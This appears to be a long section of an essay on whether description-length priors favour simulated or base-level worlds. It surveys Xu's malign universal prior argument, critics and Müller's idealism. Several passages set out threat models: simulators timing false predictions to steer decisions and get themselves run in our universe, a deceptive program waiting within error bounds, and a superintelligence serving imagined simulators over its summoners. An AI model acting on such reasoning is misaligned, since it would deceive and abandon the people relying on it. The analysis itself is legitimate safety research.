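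Leuenberger accepts that the result depends on the hardware. His philosopher would have had a harder decision if the copy had been running on *neuromorphic* hardware, which physically imitates the structure of neurons and needs no complex software. He says that a mind on such hardware, or on a quantum computer, could in principle have more weight than a biological one, which would make $\delta$ negative. If a simulated mind took 20 fewer bits to read than a real one, and there were a million simulated minds for each real one, the odds that we are simulated would be about a trillion to one, assuming addresses of equal length.

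A difference of 20 bits is also small compared with the uncertainties in the method. Leuenberger relies on Levin's coding theorem to estimate each probability from the length of the shortest program alone. But the theorem holds only up to a constant, which could be more than 20 bits. The number of extra bits also depends on the reference machine. The difference would have to be much larger than these uncertainties before we could trust even its sign.

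Nobody has calculated the description lengths. Leuenberger says that calculating them accurately would require the ultimate laws of physics, a full understanding of how the brain works, and a way to represent conscious experience mathematically. In his earlier paper, he calls finding good approximations a "grand challenge" for future research.

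## The view that description length favours simulators

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that simulators could make a description shorter, whereas the arguments for the base level assume that they make it longer. Some very short programs compute universes unlike ours, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them. If those beings reproduce the data that someone here observes, the shortest program for that data may be one that computes their universe instead of ours.

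Xu (2020) restates the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He calls the universal prior *malign* because the simulators would have their own aims and could use false predictions to influence anyone who relied on it. Most of the debate has taken place on the forum LessWrong. The forum's list of posts on the subject, *Malign Prior Arguments*, has ten entries, the newest from April 2025. Nearly all the numbers in the debate are rough guesses.

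### From a short program to a false prediction

Xu imagines using the universal prior to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person's surroundings, the Earth or the whole universe, and then pick out the typing. The universal prior favours short programs, however long they take to run, so it may favour simulating the whole universe, which had simpler starting conditions than the Earth. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and print what they report.

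To show how an indirect program can be shorter than a direct one, Xu invents a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. A program with 1,000 letters and digits would then need 10,000. Python has a command, "exec", that runs any text in quotation marks as a program. Typing those four letters ten times each and putting the original program in quotation marks takes only about 1,040.

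The description that goes through another universe begins with a short program in which life evolves. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. With a suitable language, hobbyists have written it in as few as 6 bytes (48 bits). Xu guesses that intelligent life could arise from a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square, which takes another 8 bytes to specify.

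If the inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that short programs compute their universe. Anyone elsewhere who uses the universal prior therefore gives some weight to what those programs print. What a program prints depends on its *output channel*, the rule by which it reads bits off the universe it computes. In the Game of Life, the rule might be to read one particular cell at regular intervals.

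The inhabitants can't see which cell a program reads, but they can work out which channels have the shortest descriptions, such as cells near the starting pattern, and send the same message through all those they can control. Some of their guesses will be wrong. If a program reads living cells as 0 when the inhabitants meant 1, it prints their message with every bit flipped, fails to match the data and drops out, but the plan needs only one short program that reads the message as intended.

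To decide what to send, the inhabitants simulate other universes and look for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions. They copy the data those people have observed and continue predicting correctly until a false prediction would serve their aims. Xu's most extreme example is a decision about which computer program to write and run next. By influencing it, the inhabitants might get people to write a program that runs the inhabitants themselves, and so enter our universe.

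Xu argues that the simulators' program can print correct data and then go wrong without an instruction saying when to switch. The program only computes the simulators' universe, and the switch follows from what they decide to do there. It therefore avoids the extra length that such an instruction would add compared with a program that is always correct.

### Two budgets for one stream of data

Suppose someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision based on data from a camera. The direct explanation of the data needs a program for the laws of physics and a location code that finds the camera and reads it. Hutter guesses that the laws might take as few as 16,000 bits. If the location code takes another 1,000 (an invented figure), the total is 17,000.

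Xu suggests that specifying the simulators' universe and output channel takes about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, although he thinks anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes is reasonable. If only one such civilisation in a thousand would attempt the plan, that adds about 10 bits, giving the simulators a starting total of about 138 bits.

Simulators must also divide their effort among the streams of data they could copy. If they write a different stream into each of 1,024 cells, for example, a program needs 10 bits to specify which cell to read. In general, a stream that gets a fraction $f$ of their effort takes $\log_2(1/f)$ bits to specify.

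If the simulators copied every possible stream in proportion to its weight under direct descriptions, the camera's share would be about $2^{-17000}$. The explanation by simulation would then take 17,138 bits, 138 more than the direct one. Any bits needed to locate the camera in our universe would count towards both explanations.

Simulators can shorten the description by leaving out streams that don't matter to them. The universal prior gives weight to data from inside stars and dust clouds, where nobody is making decisions. If the important streams have only a fraction $2^{-A}$ of the total weight, targeting only those streams multiplies each one's share by $2^A$, which saves $A$ bits.

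| Bits saved by aiming | Bits to pick out this stream | Simulators' total | Shorter explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,000 | 17,138 | Direct, by 138 |
| 40 | 16,960 | 17,098 | Direct, by 98 |
| 138 | 16,862 | 17,000 | Neither |
| 200 | 16,800 | 16,938 | Simulators', by 62 |

In the last row, the odds are nearly five quintillion to one that the data come from simulators. If $D$ is the length of the direct explanation, the simulators' explanation has length

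$$138 + D - A$$

It is shorter than $D$ whenever $A$ is more than 138. The length of our own laws of physics makes no difference, because it appears on both sides.

This is compatible with the result for nested worlds, where a level of simulations could never outweigh the level above it as long as programs used the same code throughout. The simulators here have a total weight of only $2^{-138}$. They outweigh direct descriptions in the last row because all of their weight is on important streams, while direct descriptions give those streams only $2^{-200}$ in total.

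### How much aiming could save

Xu thinks simulators would care only about people whose reference machine gives the simulators' universe a short program, perhaps one universe in a million or a billion. That saves 20 to 30 bits. By his estimate, they save another 10 if only one decision in a thousand is important. The total of 30 to 40 bits is well short of 138.

But there are other things the simulators can leave out, such as universes without life and civilisations that never invent the universal prior. Xu doesn't estimate these separately. He says instead that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so any program that fits them must be at least a million bytes long. Specifying the simulators' universe would take at most a thousand of those bytes, leaving plenty to specify the decision. This step is weak because a program can be far shorter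 than its output. Hutter estimates that the laws that produce every camera and all its data take at most 20,000 bytes. Xu admits to some "cart-horse issues" here.

Aiming can also save only a limited number of bits. If the simulators' universe is so hospitable to life, some of its inhabitants may use the universal prior for important decisions. A direct program for one of their data streams needs 112 bits to describe their universe, by Xu's estimate, plus a location code of $L$ bits. The important streams therefore have a total weight of at least $2^{-(112+L)}$, so $A$ can't be more than $112 + L$. Since the simulators need $A$ to be more than 138, they can win only if $L$ is more than 26.

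This view requires that it take more bits to find an important decision-maker's data than to find a channel that someone has deliberately made easy to find. This seems plausible. Hutter needed 111 bits to pick out one person in our universe, before reading any of that person's experiences.

However, a program could find such data without naming a person, by searching universes for anyone making important decisions with the universal prior and copying what they observe. This would save as many bits as the simulators save by aiming, and no one in the program would have a reason to lie. The comparison then depends on whether "data that an important decision depends on" has a shorter description than "a signal that intelligent beings have made conspicuous", and nobody has calculated either length. The second seems easier to recognise, but the beings also have to want to send it and guess the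 right channel.

The argument gives much less reason to think that the person at the desk is simulated. Nothing important depends on that morning, and the person isn't using the universal prior to make decisions, so simulators would gain little by copying what the person sees. However, Xu mentions that some simulators might enjoy making good predictions.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth at first rejected the argument because the simulators' explanation also has to specify the planet on which someone is making predictions. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), he explains why he came to take it more seriously. He calls that planet's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria.

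His post quotes a reply by Wei Dai, who had proposed UDASSA. Dai supposes that both universes have the same laws, $P$, but different starting conditions, $I_P$ and $I_A$. He compares the lengths

$$K(P) + K(I_P \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the planet})$$

and

$$K(P) + K(I_A \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the simulation})$$

where $K(I_P \mid P)$ is the number of bits needed to describe $I_P$ once $P$ is known. In Dai's example, the simulators physically rebuild Predictoria and hide tiny machines in it that can change events. Their technology adds nothing to the description, because it develops naturally from $I_A$. Each copy therefore has about the same weight as the original, and a trillion copies would outweigh it.

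This works only if a trillion copies can have addresses as short as the original's. If each copy's address consists of a class and an index, the index takes about 40 bits, which would cancel the advantage of there being a trillion copies, just as the index did for a million simulated minds.

Wyeth was persuaded by a different argument. The universal prior has no built-in assumption that the data belong to a thinking being, so specifying that they come from a robot's sensors or a person's brain takes extra bits. Simulators would copy only decision-makers, so their explanation doesn't need most of those bits. But anything that makes predictions about our universe is already part of it, and Wyeth thinks it is a mistake to treat this as an unlikely coincidence, as the universal prior does. He compares the result to arguing that God exists because it would otherwise be surprising to be a person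 and not a rock.

A review published with Xu's post makes a similar diagnosis in a story about wizards who summon a superintelligent being to save their world. The being easily understands the danger but wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid from a nearby village. It decides that the best explanation is that simulators created its point of view and sets out to please them instead of the wizards.

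If this diagnosis is right, much of the simulators' advantage comes from a poor choice of prior. Someone who assumed from the start that their data belonged to a thinking being would not need extra bits to specify that fact, so simulators couldn't shorten the description by supplying it. Simulators might still shorten it somewhat by choosing among thinking beings.

Wyeth also says that Adversaria must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have vast computing power and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Early life matters because a program may need many bits to specify a very late time. Xu answers that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

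### Competing simulators

Simulators in different universes would presumably want different things. If as many of them push a decision one way as the other, their influence cancels out. If they foresee this, they may not bother to try.

Xu replies that the influence need not be evenly spread. The simplest universe whose simulators care about a given decision might have more influence than all the others combined. Even if a hundred universes were equally simple, their simulators could take turns, each acting on 1% of occasions. The penalty for each would be about 6.6 bits. Xu thinks they would stick to this because any who cheated could expect others who reason the same way to cheat too.

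He also considers whether simulators would have nothing to gain if everyone realised that the universal prior was malign, since nobody would then use it for important decisions. This argument fails if some civilisation starts using the prior before noticing the danger. Alternatively, people could let very detailed historical facts determine their reference machine, so that simulators would have to reproduce that history precisely before they could tell which predictions to target.

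### What the error bound allows

The bound on the universal prior's total regret also limits how often simulators can mislead anyone. In the last row of the table, the direct explanation's weight is about $2^{-62}$ times the simulators' weight. If the direct explanation is correct, the mixture can lose at most about 62 bits more than the direct explanation does from then on.

If all the simulators lie at once, the mixture gives the truth a probability of about $2^{-62}$. It loses the full 62 bits, and observing the truth immediately eliminates the simulators' programs. If simulators whose programs hold half the total weight lie on each occasion, the mixture loses one bit each time, so this can happen about 62 times.

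That limit does not help if a single decision determines everything the simulators care about, because it applies to the total bits of error, regardless of how much each error matters. In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one commenter relies on such bounds, and the reply is that a deceptive program can stay well within them and wait for the right moment.

Some lies never count towards the bound. Suppose people ask what would happen under each of two policies, and the simulators falsely predict that one would be a disaster. If people then choose the other policy, they never observe anything that contradicts the prediction.

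Wyeth expects the threat to fade for a different reason. He thinks simulators would intervene at pivotal moments, which he takes to have short descriptions. Fewer than 2,048 programs are at most 10 bits long, so fewer than 2,048 moments can have descriptions that short, and such moments become rare as time goes on. People who keep seeing no interference should eventually become confident that they are not in a simulation of this kind, though Wyeth admits that this could take many years. Dai adds that the simulators could stop each simulation some time after interfering and start a new one from an untouched copy. The simulations would then keep their combined weight however long people observed nothing unusual.

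### Simulators with finite computing power

The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) that simulators in a computable universe can't calculate the universal prior, or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. At best, they can simulate people who use an approximation of it.

Even this leads to a problem, because an approximation that gives weight to the simulators' universe must run a program for it. The simulators would have to simulate a universe containing a computer that simulates them. Each level includes irrelevant galaxies, so it runs more slowly than the one above. By the time the innermost copy reached the moment when someone reads the simulators' output, that moment would be far in the simulators' past. They might instead predict what the person will need without running the simulation that far, but nostalgebraist thinks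 this would be very difficult over such long periods.

He also argues that people with limited computing power would choose a method that favours fast programs. Such a method would give very little weight to a program that computes a whole universe before printing anything. So the simulators can influence the universal prior, which they can't calculate, but would have little influence on the methods they can simulate.

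A reader replied that it is often possible to manipulate a process without reproducing it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess, without building a copy of it, which signals make officials trust an adviser. On this view, it is reasonable to assume that intelligent simulators would approximate the universal prior well and to work out the details later.

According to nostalgebraist, that assumption may remove what decides the outcome. Someone studying how air flows past a wing can't ignore the thin layer of air next to the surface, because it has a large effect. Small approximation errors could matter just as much when each level of simulation depends on the next. We can therefore infer little about people using real computers from the simulators' success in the ideal case, though this doesn't show that the simulators would fail.

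### The speed prior

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior that takes running time into account. In Xu's description, this *speed prior* adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If program $p$ has length $\ell(p)$ and runs for $t(p)$ steps, its weight is roughly

$$2^{-(\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p))} = \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p)}$$

Under the speed prior, doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as adding one bit to its length does. On the toy machine, B has twice the weight of D, but if D took four times as long as B to run, the ratio would be 8 to 1. A shorter running time, like a shorter length, doesn't by itself show that B is more likely to be true.

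Simulations inside other universes are slow because the program must compute the simulators evolving, learning their own physics and simulating other universes, along with everything else around them. If this takes a billion times as many steps as computing our universe directly, it adds 30 bits to the explanation with simulators. If the simulators are themselves simulated with the same slowdown, the total is 60 extra bits.

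But the penalty is only logarithmic, so it may not be enough to reverse the ranking. In the last row of the table, the simulators lead by 62 bits. A billionfold slowdown reduces that lead to 32 bits, and a second reduces it to 2. Reversing the ranking would take a total slowdown of more than about $5 \times 10^{18}$. Xu says only that the speed prior *might* reduce the simulators' weight, since a universe with very fast simulators could still come out ahead.

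He also mentions an argument by Evan Hubinger that favouring speed doesn't guarantee safety. A program may first search for a good way to make predictions and then use what it finds. If finding a fast method takes longer than finding a slow one, the quickest program overall may use the slow one, whose spare running time could serve some other purpose.

A penalty for running time also lowers the weight of the direct explanation, because it too computes a whole universe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this takes $2^{400}$ steps, while a program that predicts the camera's output from rough patterns takes only $2^{50}$. The rough program could be 349 bits longer and still have more weight. It might not specify what the world is made of or what computes it. A speed prior can therefore protect someone from simulators by favouring a program that doesn't specify whether the world is simulated.

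### Matolcsi on probabilities and stakes

Counting observers can produce the same problem without description length. David Matolcsi presents this version in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). In his example, people ask an honest AI system, the Oracle, whether in ten years their president will approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to their demands. Simulations containing only the Oracle would take little compute to run, so it concludes that it is probably in one. It also expects most simulators to have values closer to the aliens' and to reward surrender by reporting that the president is satisfied. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

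Matolcsi uses description length only because the universe may be infinite, which rules out equal weights for all observers. He finds it strange to give moments of experience more weight because they are easier to locate. A friend who accepts this weighting told him that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have been good for everyone's soul, since it made the experiences near it easier to locate.

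He responds by weighting each possibility by how much is at stake. Suppose there is a 99% probability that a decision is taking place in a short simulation, but the decision would matter a million times more at the base level. The base level then gets a weight of $0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000$, and the simulation gets 0.99. The Oracle goes wrong partly because people ask it for a probability and ignore this difference in stakes.

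Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks he is probably in a short simulation, but he acts as though he lives at the base level. For example, he thinks there is a decent chance that he will see a message of thanks in the sky when he finishes writing, but he wouldn't bet $100 on it, because the money would be worthless if the simulation ended.

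## The view that there is nothing to rank

Matolcsi assumes that there is a fact about which kind of world he is in. Some people deny this, arguing that if a simulated world and an unsimulated one match in everything their inhabitants could ever observe, then "simulated" and "base-level" are two names for one hypothesis, and there is nothing for a prior to rank.

### What a program leaves out

The universal prior assigns probabilities to observations. On the toy machine, program B, which prints 010101…, has a weight of 1/4. Someone might run B on a laptop, or B might be the law of a world that no machine computes. The code is 10 in both cases, so the 1/4 isn't the probability that the alternating world is at the base level.

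Those who argue that description length favours the base level compare a direct program for our world with a longer one that goes through an outer world. But the extra length counts against our being simulated only if the two programs describe different situations. Suppose people in an outer world run our laws of physics on a machine and never interfere. Then both programs print exactly what we observe, and the shorter one describes our world accurately but leaves out the outer world.

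### A program for every universe

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe. The Great Programmer's computer lists all possible programs and divides its time among them. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on, so program $k$ gets a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the total. This method, called *dovetailing*, eventually reaches every moment of every universe. The inhabitants of a universe far down the list can't notice the long delays between steps, because their clocks are part of the computation.

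Running everything takes a much shorter program than running one universe picked arbitrarily. Schmidhuber writes histories with three symbols, so there are $3^n$ histories of $n$ symbols, but fewer than $3^{n-10}$ programs with fewer than $n-10$ symbols. So fewer than one history in 59,049 has a program more than ten symbols shorter than itself. For nearly all the others, a program has to be about as long as the history, whereas a short program is enough to list and run all programs. (Like Hutter's list of whole numbers, the output is useless for prediction without a location code.)

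Some of these universes contain another Great Programmer, who builds another computer and runs all the universes again, and Schmidhuber points out that such chains can go on forever. The program for any universe on the list, which we can call A, runs on the outermost computer, on computers inside other universes, and on computers inside the universes that those computers run. Each run goes through the same states in the same order. If we treat the outermost list as a mathematical object that nobody built, A describes a base-level world and also a simulated world at every depth. Depth belongs to a particular run of the program, so an inhabitant who knew every symbol of A still couldn't work out her own depth from it.

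Schmidhuber doesn't conclude that depth is meaningless. His picture alone doesn't imply it either, because each run contains its own copy of the inhabitant, and she can ask which copy she is. Location codes offer an answer by giving each copy a weight. To dismiss the question, one would also have to deny that she is any particular copy.

### Müller's algorithmic idealism

The physicist Markus Müller does deny this. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller 2025) begins with a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan their brain and simulate them after death. The patient asks whether they will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that this is a non-question, because there is a person in the bed now, there will be a computer running a simulation later, and there is nothing else to be uncertain about. Müller thinks this can't be the whole answer, because the patient can go through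 with the experiment and will then experience some outcome. He therefore treats "what should I expect to experience next?" as the basic question, instead of "what is the world like?"

In Müller's theory, everything about an observer at a given moment depends on their *self state*. This is an abstract pattern, which for a human being would include memories, current experiences and unconscious parts of the mind. An observer in one self state will be in another one next, with the probabilities that an ideal method of induction would give. In a preliminary version called the *bit model*, self states are strings of bits, and each moment adds one bit. If the current state is $x$, the probability that the next bit is $b$ is

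$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}$$

where $M$ is the universal prior. Müller accepts as predictions only results that hold for every choice of universal computer. He also regards these probabilities as objective chances and not as anybody's beliefs. They are his law of nature, and they replace the laws of physics instead of supplementing them.

Since the law doesn't mention a world, Müller has to explain why there seems to be one. He proves that for any computable process $\mu$, the observer's probabilities converge on those of $\mu$ with a probability of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$. This lower bound is highest for simple processes, so observers should not be surprised to find simple laws around them, as if they lived in a world that follows those laws.

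One self state can have many physical copies. The person at the desk might have one in a biological brain and a million in computers. Müller holds that the person is the pattern all these copies share, and that it is a mistake to ask which copy the person is. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) compare this to asking whether the number five is really the number of fingers on your left hand or on your right.

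This leads Müller to reject Bostrom's step from "most people are simulated" to "you are probably simulated". Suppose one person says that tomorrow will be ordinary because we live in base reality, and another says it will be ordinary because we live in a very accurate simulation of it. Müller thinks both are making a category mistake and neither is closer to the truth, so he doesn't claim that we are probably unsimulated either.

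Experiences do have probabilities. An example is the experience of seeing the Moon vanish and a laughing face appear in its place to announce that it created us. After a lifetime of ordinary nights, induction makes this experience improbable, however many simulations there are. Müller admits that he still has to prove this within a specific model.

He makes an exception for simulations that aren't *isolated*. A simulation is isolated if it runs without outside intervention, and its inhabitants can then just as correctly treat their world as standing alone. If information gets in from the outer world, for example because the operators change something, it does make sense to say that the inhabitants are in a simulation.

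### Switching off a simulation

Müller asks us to imagine running an isolated simulation and watching an inhabitant, Charlie, on a screen. If we switch off the computer, the pattern that represented her disappears. But in his theory, the chances of what she experiences next depend only on her self state, and ideal induction from that state would still yield the laws of her world, so she goes on experiencing it. Müller compares the simulation to a movie rather than a zoo, because destroying a film doesn't harm its characters.

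Suppose we intervene in the simulation by putting a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. On the screen, she is astonished. But we haven't changed the self state she was in just before the rabbit appeared, so the chances of what she experiences next are the same as before, and she will probably continue in a world without the rabbit. Müller calls the astonished person on the screen a *probabilistic changeling*. She is as conscious as Charlie was and remembers Charlie's life, but she is a very improbable continuation of it.

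These conclusions hold only for observers whose self states contain enough information. In *Law without law*, Müller (2018) argues but does not fully prove that induction can't recover an observer's world from a self state much simpler than that world's laws and a code for the observer's location combined. What happens to such an observer may then differ from what outsiders see, even if nobody intervenes.

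The reasoning also applies to cases without computers. In another of Müller's examples, a meteorite has a 99% chance of hitting a man called Bob. His friend Alice should expect to see him die. But Bob must have a next self state, so an outcome in which he has none is irrelevant to what he will experience. Müller can't yet say what Bob would experience instead, because observers in the bit model never forget anything. He speculates that Bob would lose much of his memory.

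Müller assumes from the start that an observer always has a next experience, so he can't present this as a result about simulations. He builds the assumption into the formula by dividing by $M(x0) + M(x1)$ instead of $M(x)$, which removes the programs that print $x$ and then nothing more. The doctor could accept the same universal prior, keep these programs, and interpret their weight as the probability that the patient experiences nothing more.

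Müller's updated version of *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) returns to the patient and advises them to "be hopeful". They may wake up in a simulated world if it is simple enough, but they are unlikely to wake up in a complicated paradise designed around their wishes. They may also have wasted their money, because the simulated world exists as a mathematical structure whether or not the company runs it.

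Nobody else can check this, since the simulated patient will report having woken up whatever happened to the original. Müller answers that his theory also makes predictions everyone can check, and that their success is evidence for the private ones. But a physicalist who accepts the usual laws, and thinks that switching off a simulation kills the people in it, expects the same public observations. As with the morning at the desk, the shared evidence can't separate the two views. A better argument for Müller's theory is that it explains why there are simple laws, whereas physicists usually assume them, and this might justify giving it a higher prior.

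### McQueen's objections

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen believes in an external world governed by laws of physics. He and Müller wrote their July 2026 paper as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to clarify their dispute. They would count it as a success if Müller either found new arguments that answered McQueen's objections or conceded that his theory needed more work.

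McQueen asks what Müller's probabilities are probabilities *of*. One possible answer is that selves exist in addition to self states and jump from one to another, like souls. In that case, if a relative you are talking to jumps into a very improbable state, the body in front of you carries on talking without a self.

Alternatively, a self might be nothing more than a series of connected states, as the philosopher Derek Parfit thought. McQueen argues that Parfit's connections depend on bodies and brains that persist in space and time, but Müller's strings of bits aren't located anywhere. A state in which someone reads a sentence has continuations in which they read the next sentence, reread the same one or throw the paper away. If only the most probable continuation counted as the same self, nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone.

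Müller replies that his theory doesn't need selves. Suppose someone duplicates Alice, then duplicates both copies, and so on for $n$ rounds. All $2^n$ people at the end are conscious and remember being Alice. The theory gives her a chance of ending up as each of them, although no record could show which one she became. Some of them will have had experiences that seem to refute the theory, but Alice is unlikely to end up as one of those. Müller adds that physicists use the probabilities in quantum theory successfully even though they still disagree about what those probabilities mean.

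The comparison with quantum theory doesn't help much. Physicists can repeat an experiment thousands of times and compare the frequencies with their predictions, whatever the probabilities mean. Nobody can do this for Alice, because all $2^n$ outcomes occur every time. When Müller says that *she* is unlikely to end up as one of the unlucky people, he seems to need something that becomes one of the resulting people and not another, which is what McQueen was asking about. McQueen and Müller agree that the interpretation of the probabilities needs more work, partly because there are no repeatable public experiments.

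McQueen's other objection concerns unconscious information. Müller would count signals in an insect's nervous system that indicate the edge of a table as part of its self state, even if the insect isn't aware of them. McQueen argues that a Boltzmann brain's self state could also contain traces of the surroundings that are about to destroy it, which would make its destruction a probable next experience. Müller answers that nearly all such brains are random fluctuations, so their states contain almost no information about their surroundings.

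This answer doesn't cover simulated people, because they aren't random fluctuations. Someone designed the machine that produces them, so unnoticed details of their self states might reflect how it works or what its operators are planning. Müller mentions simulated people who believe they are living ordinary lives and will later learn the truth, and whose complete self states would support very different predictions from the conscious part alone. So even if his law is correct, the person at the desk can't use it to dismiss an intervention as improbable, because they don't know their complete self state. Müller accepts that he still has to explain what people should expect when they know only part of it.

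### Chalmers on simulated worlds as real worlds

The philosopher David Chalmers also thinks that being simulated would matter less than people suppose, but for a different reason. In *Reality+* (2022), he argues that a simulated world is a real world made of computation. If we are in a simulation, the pen that rolls off the desk is a real pen and really falls. It is made of particles, as physicists say, and the particles are made of bits. The person at the desk can therefore be confident that a pen is on the floor without first deciding how likely they are to be simulated.

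Unlike Müller, Chalmers thinks there is a fact about whether a computer in another world produces ours, even if nobody ever intervenes. On his view, pens would ultimately be made of different things under the two hypotheses, so a prior can rank them. His view also suggests that if Charlie's world consists of the computer's activity, switching off the computer would end that world, whereas for Müller her experiences never depended on the computer.

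### The price of a different future

The main objection to the claim that there is nothing to rank is that the hypotheses differ wherever their futures differ. Simulators can intervene in a simulation or stop it, but nobody can do this to a base-level world from outside. Müller concedes part of this by making an exception for simulations that aren't isolated. How much the objection matters depends on how much weight the prior gives to futures in which simulators intervene or stop the simulation.

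One world's law might be to print a 1 at every step, and another's might be the same except for a single 0 at step $t$. A program for the second world has to specify $t$, which generally takes about $K(t)$ more bits. According to Müller, the universal prior correspondingly gives a 0 after $n$ ones a probability of $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, which is around $1/n$ for most $n$.

A typical $t$ near $2^{60}$ therefore takes roughly 60 bits to specify. In a world that takes a billion steps per second, $2^{60}$ steps last about 36.5 years, and the probability that its law fails at one particular step around then is about one in a quintillion. Some steps take far fewer bits to specify. The number $2^{60}$ itself has a short description, and a program could also wait for an event, such as the first time anyone in the world runs a simulation. Describing that event takes the same number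 of bits whether it happens early or late.

However, the 60 bits specify only one exact step. Someone who worries about simulators wants to know whether they will *ever* intervene, so we have to add up the weights of all the possible steps. The self-delimiting code we used to number the million rooms needs 74 bits for a number just above $2^{60}$, because it also has to mark where the number ends. That code gives the following weights:

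| When the law fails | Weight relative to a law that never fails |
|---|---|
| At one particular step just after $2^{60}$ | $2^{-74}$ |
| At some step from $2^{60}$ up to $2^{61}$ | $2^{-14}$, or about 1 in 16,000 |
| At any step from $2^{60}$ on | about 1 in 470 |

So after 36.5 ordinary years, the odds against a failure in the next 36.5 years are about 16,000 to 1, not a quintillion to 1. A different code would give different odds. A program also has to describe what happens, and describing a rabbit in a spacesuit takes far more bits than describing a 0 among ones.

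These bit counts assume that the program has to contain the date. As in Xu's argument, a program that computes the simulators doesn't have to, and needs extra bits only to describe their world and find ours in it. Suppose that takes 40 bits, and that the simulators' plans lead them to intervene at a step just after $2^{60}$. The program that computes them is then 34 bits shorter than one that adds 74 bits for the date to our own laws. Müller's claim that the world with the rabbit is much more complicated than the world without it is true if the rabbit appears without a cause, but it may not be if a simple outer world produces people who put rabbits into simulations.

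Stopping a simulation is different because nobody inside observes it. The bit model assigns it no probability, since Müller's formula removes programs that stop. If the doctor is right, a run that stops tomorrow and one that continues are very different futures for the people inside, but Müller considers them the same future. No observation can decide between the two views.

Someone who accepts Müller's view can therefore still rank futures, for example by estimating the probability that the usual laws will fail tomorrow. A failure wouldn't prove there are simulators, because a base-level world whose own law contains an exception at step $t$ could produce the same observations. Someone who agrees with Chalmers also has to rank an undisturbed simulation against a base-level world with the same laws. They can use a description-length prior to get a number for this, but they can't use any future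 observation to check whether the number was a good one.

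## Whether the choice of programming language brings the partition problem back

These bit counts depend on a reference machine, so ranking hypotheses by description length requires choosing one, just as applying the principle of indifference requires choosing a partition. Defenders of description length usually reply that the choice matters little, because every universal computer can run the programs of every other.

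### The invariance theorem

Let $U$ and $V$ be universal machines. Since $U$ can do whatever any computer can, it has a program that reads code written for $V$ and does what $V$ would do with it. Call this program a *translator*, and suppose it is $a$ bits long. If we put it in front of the shortest program that makes $V$ print a string $x$, the two together make $U$ print $x$. In the same way, $V$ has a translator of $b$ bits for $U$'s programs. So for every string,

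$$K_U(x) \leq K_V(x) + a \quad\text{and}\quad K_V(x) \leq K_U(x) + b$$

This is the *invariance theorem*. The lengths $a$ and $b$ depend on the two machines but not on $x$. In Xu's invented Python, where programmers type everything ten times, the "exec" command is a translator that takes about 40 characters.

The theorem is most useful for long strings. Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two machines and then take longer and longer strings, the complexity per symbol becomes the same on both. For a string of a million symbols, a 130-bit translator adds only 0.00013 bits per symbol. But if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the difference in complexity can be as large as we like.

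People who ask whether they are simulated are in the second situation, because they are comparing two fixed hypotheses. Both hypotheses produce the same record of experience, so we compare the shortest program of each kind instead of the complexities of two strings. The same bounds apply, since a translator works on any program. We shouldn't count the translator itself as an outer world, or every change of language would turn base-level worlds into simulated ones. Moving from one machine to the other could lengthen one program by $a$ bits and shorten the other by $b$. The difference between their lengths can therefore change by up to $a + b$ bits, and the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of up to $2^{a+b}$.

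A lead of 20 bits, as in Leuenberger's example, is guaranteed to survive a change of programming language only if the two translators together take fewer than 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text.

### A machine for each answer

It is easy to build machines that assign different odds to the simulation hypothesis. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program for $U$ needs 900 bits to specify the laws of physics. It then needs 100 more to find a biological brain and read it, or 120 more to find a computer and read the simulated mind inside. The base-level program is 20 bits shorter, so the prior favours the base level by about a million to one.

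Machine $V$ reads the first bit of its input. If that bit is 1, $V$ runs the rest exactly as $U$ would. If it is 0, $V$ uses the rest to produce a world and then applies the 120-bit routine for reading a computer, which is built into $V$. $V$ is universal because after an initial 1 it can do anything $U$ can. Machine $W$ works the same way but has the routine for reading a brain built in instead.

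| Machine | Base-level program | Simulation program | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | 1,000 bits | 1,020 bits | $2^{20}$ to 1 for the base level |
| $V$ | 1,001 bits | 901 bits | $2^{100}$ to 1 for the simulation |
| $W$ | 901 bits | 1,021 bits | $2^{120}$ to 1 for the base level |

To imitate $V$, a program for $U$ must contain the 120-bit routine and a few instructions for applying it, perhaps 130 bits in all. $V$ needs only one bit to imitate $U$. The theorem therefore limits the shift in the lead between these two machines to 131 bits, and the actual shift is 120 bits.

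We can reverse a lead of 200 bits, or of any size, by choosing a cruder machine that runs the entire simulation program whenever its input begins with 0. That program then takes one bit to specify, and every other program takes one bit more than before.

Changing the language can also reverse a lead for the simulators. In their most favourable case based on Xu's figures, they led by 62 bits, but those figures rely on a language in which the Game of Life takes only 6 bytes. In a language where it takes 14 bytes and nothing else changes, the direct explanation wins by 2 bits.

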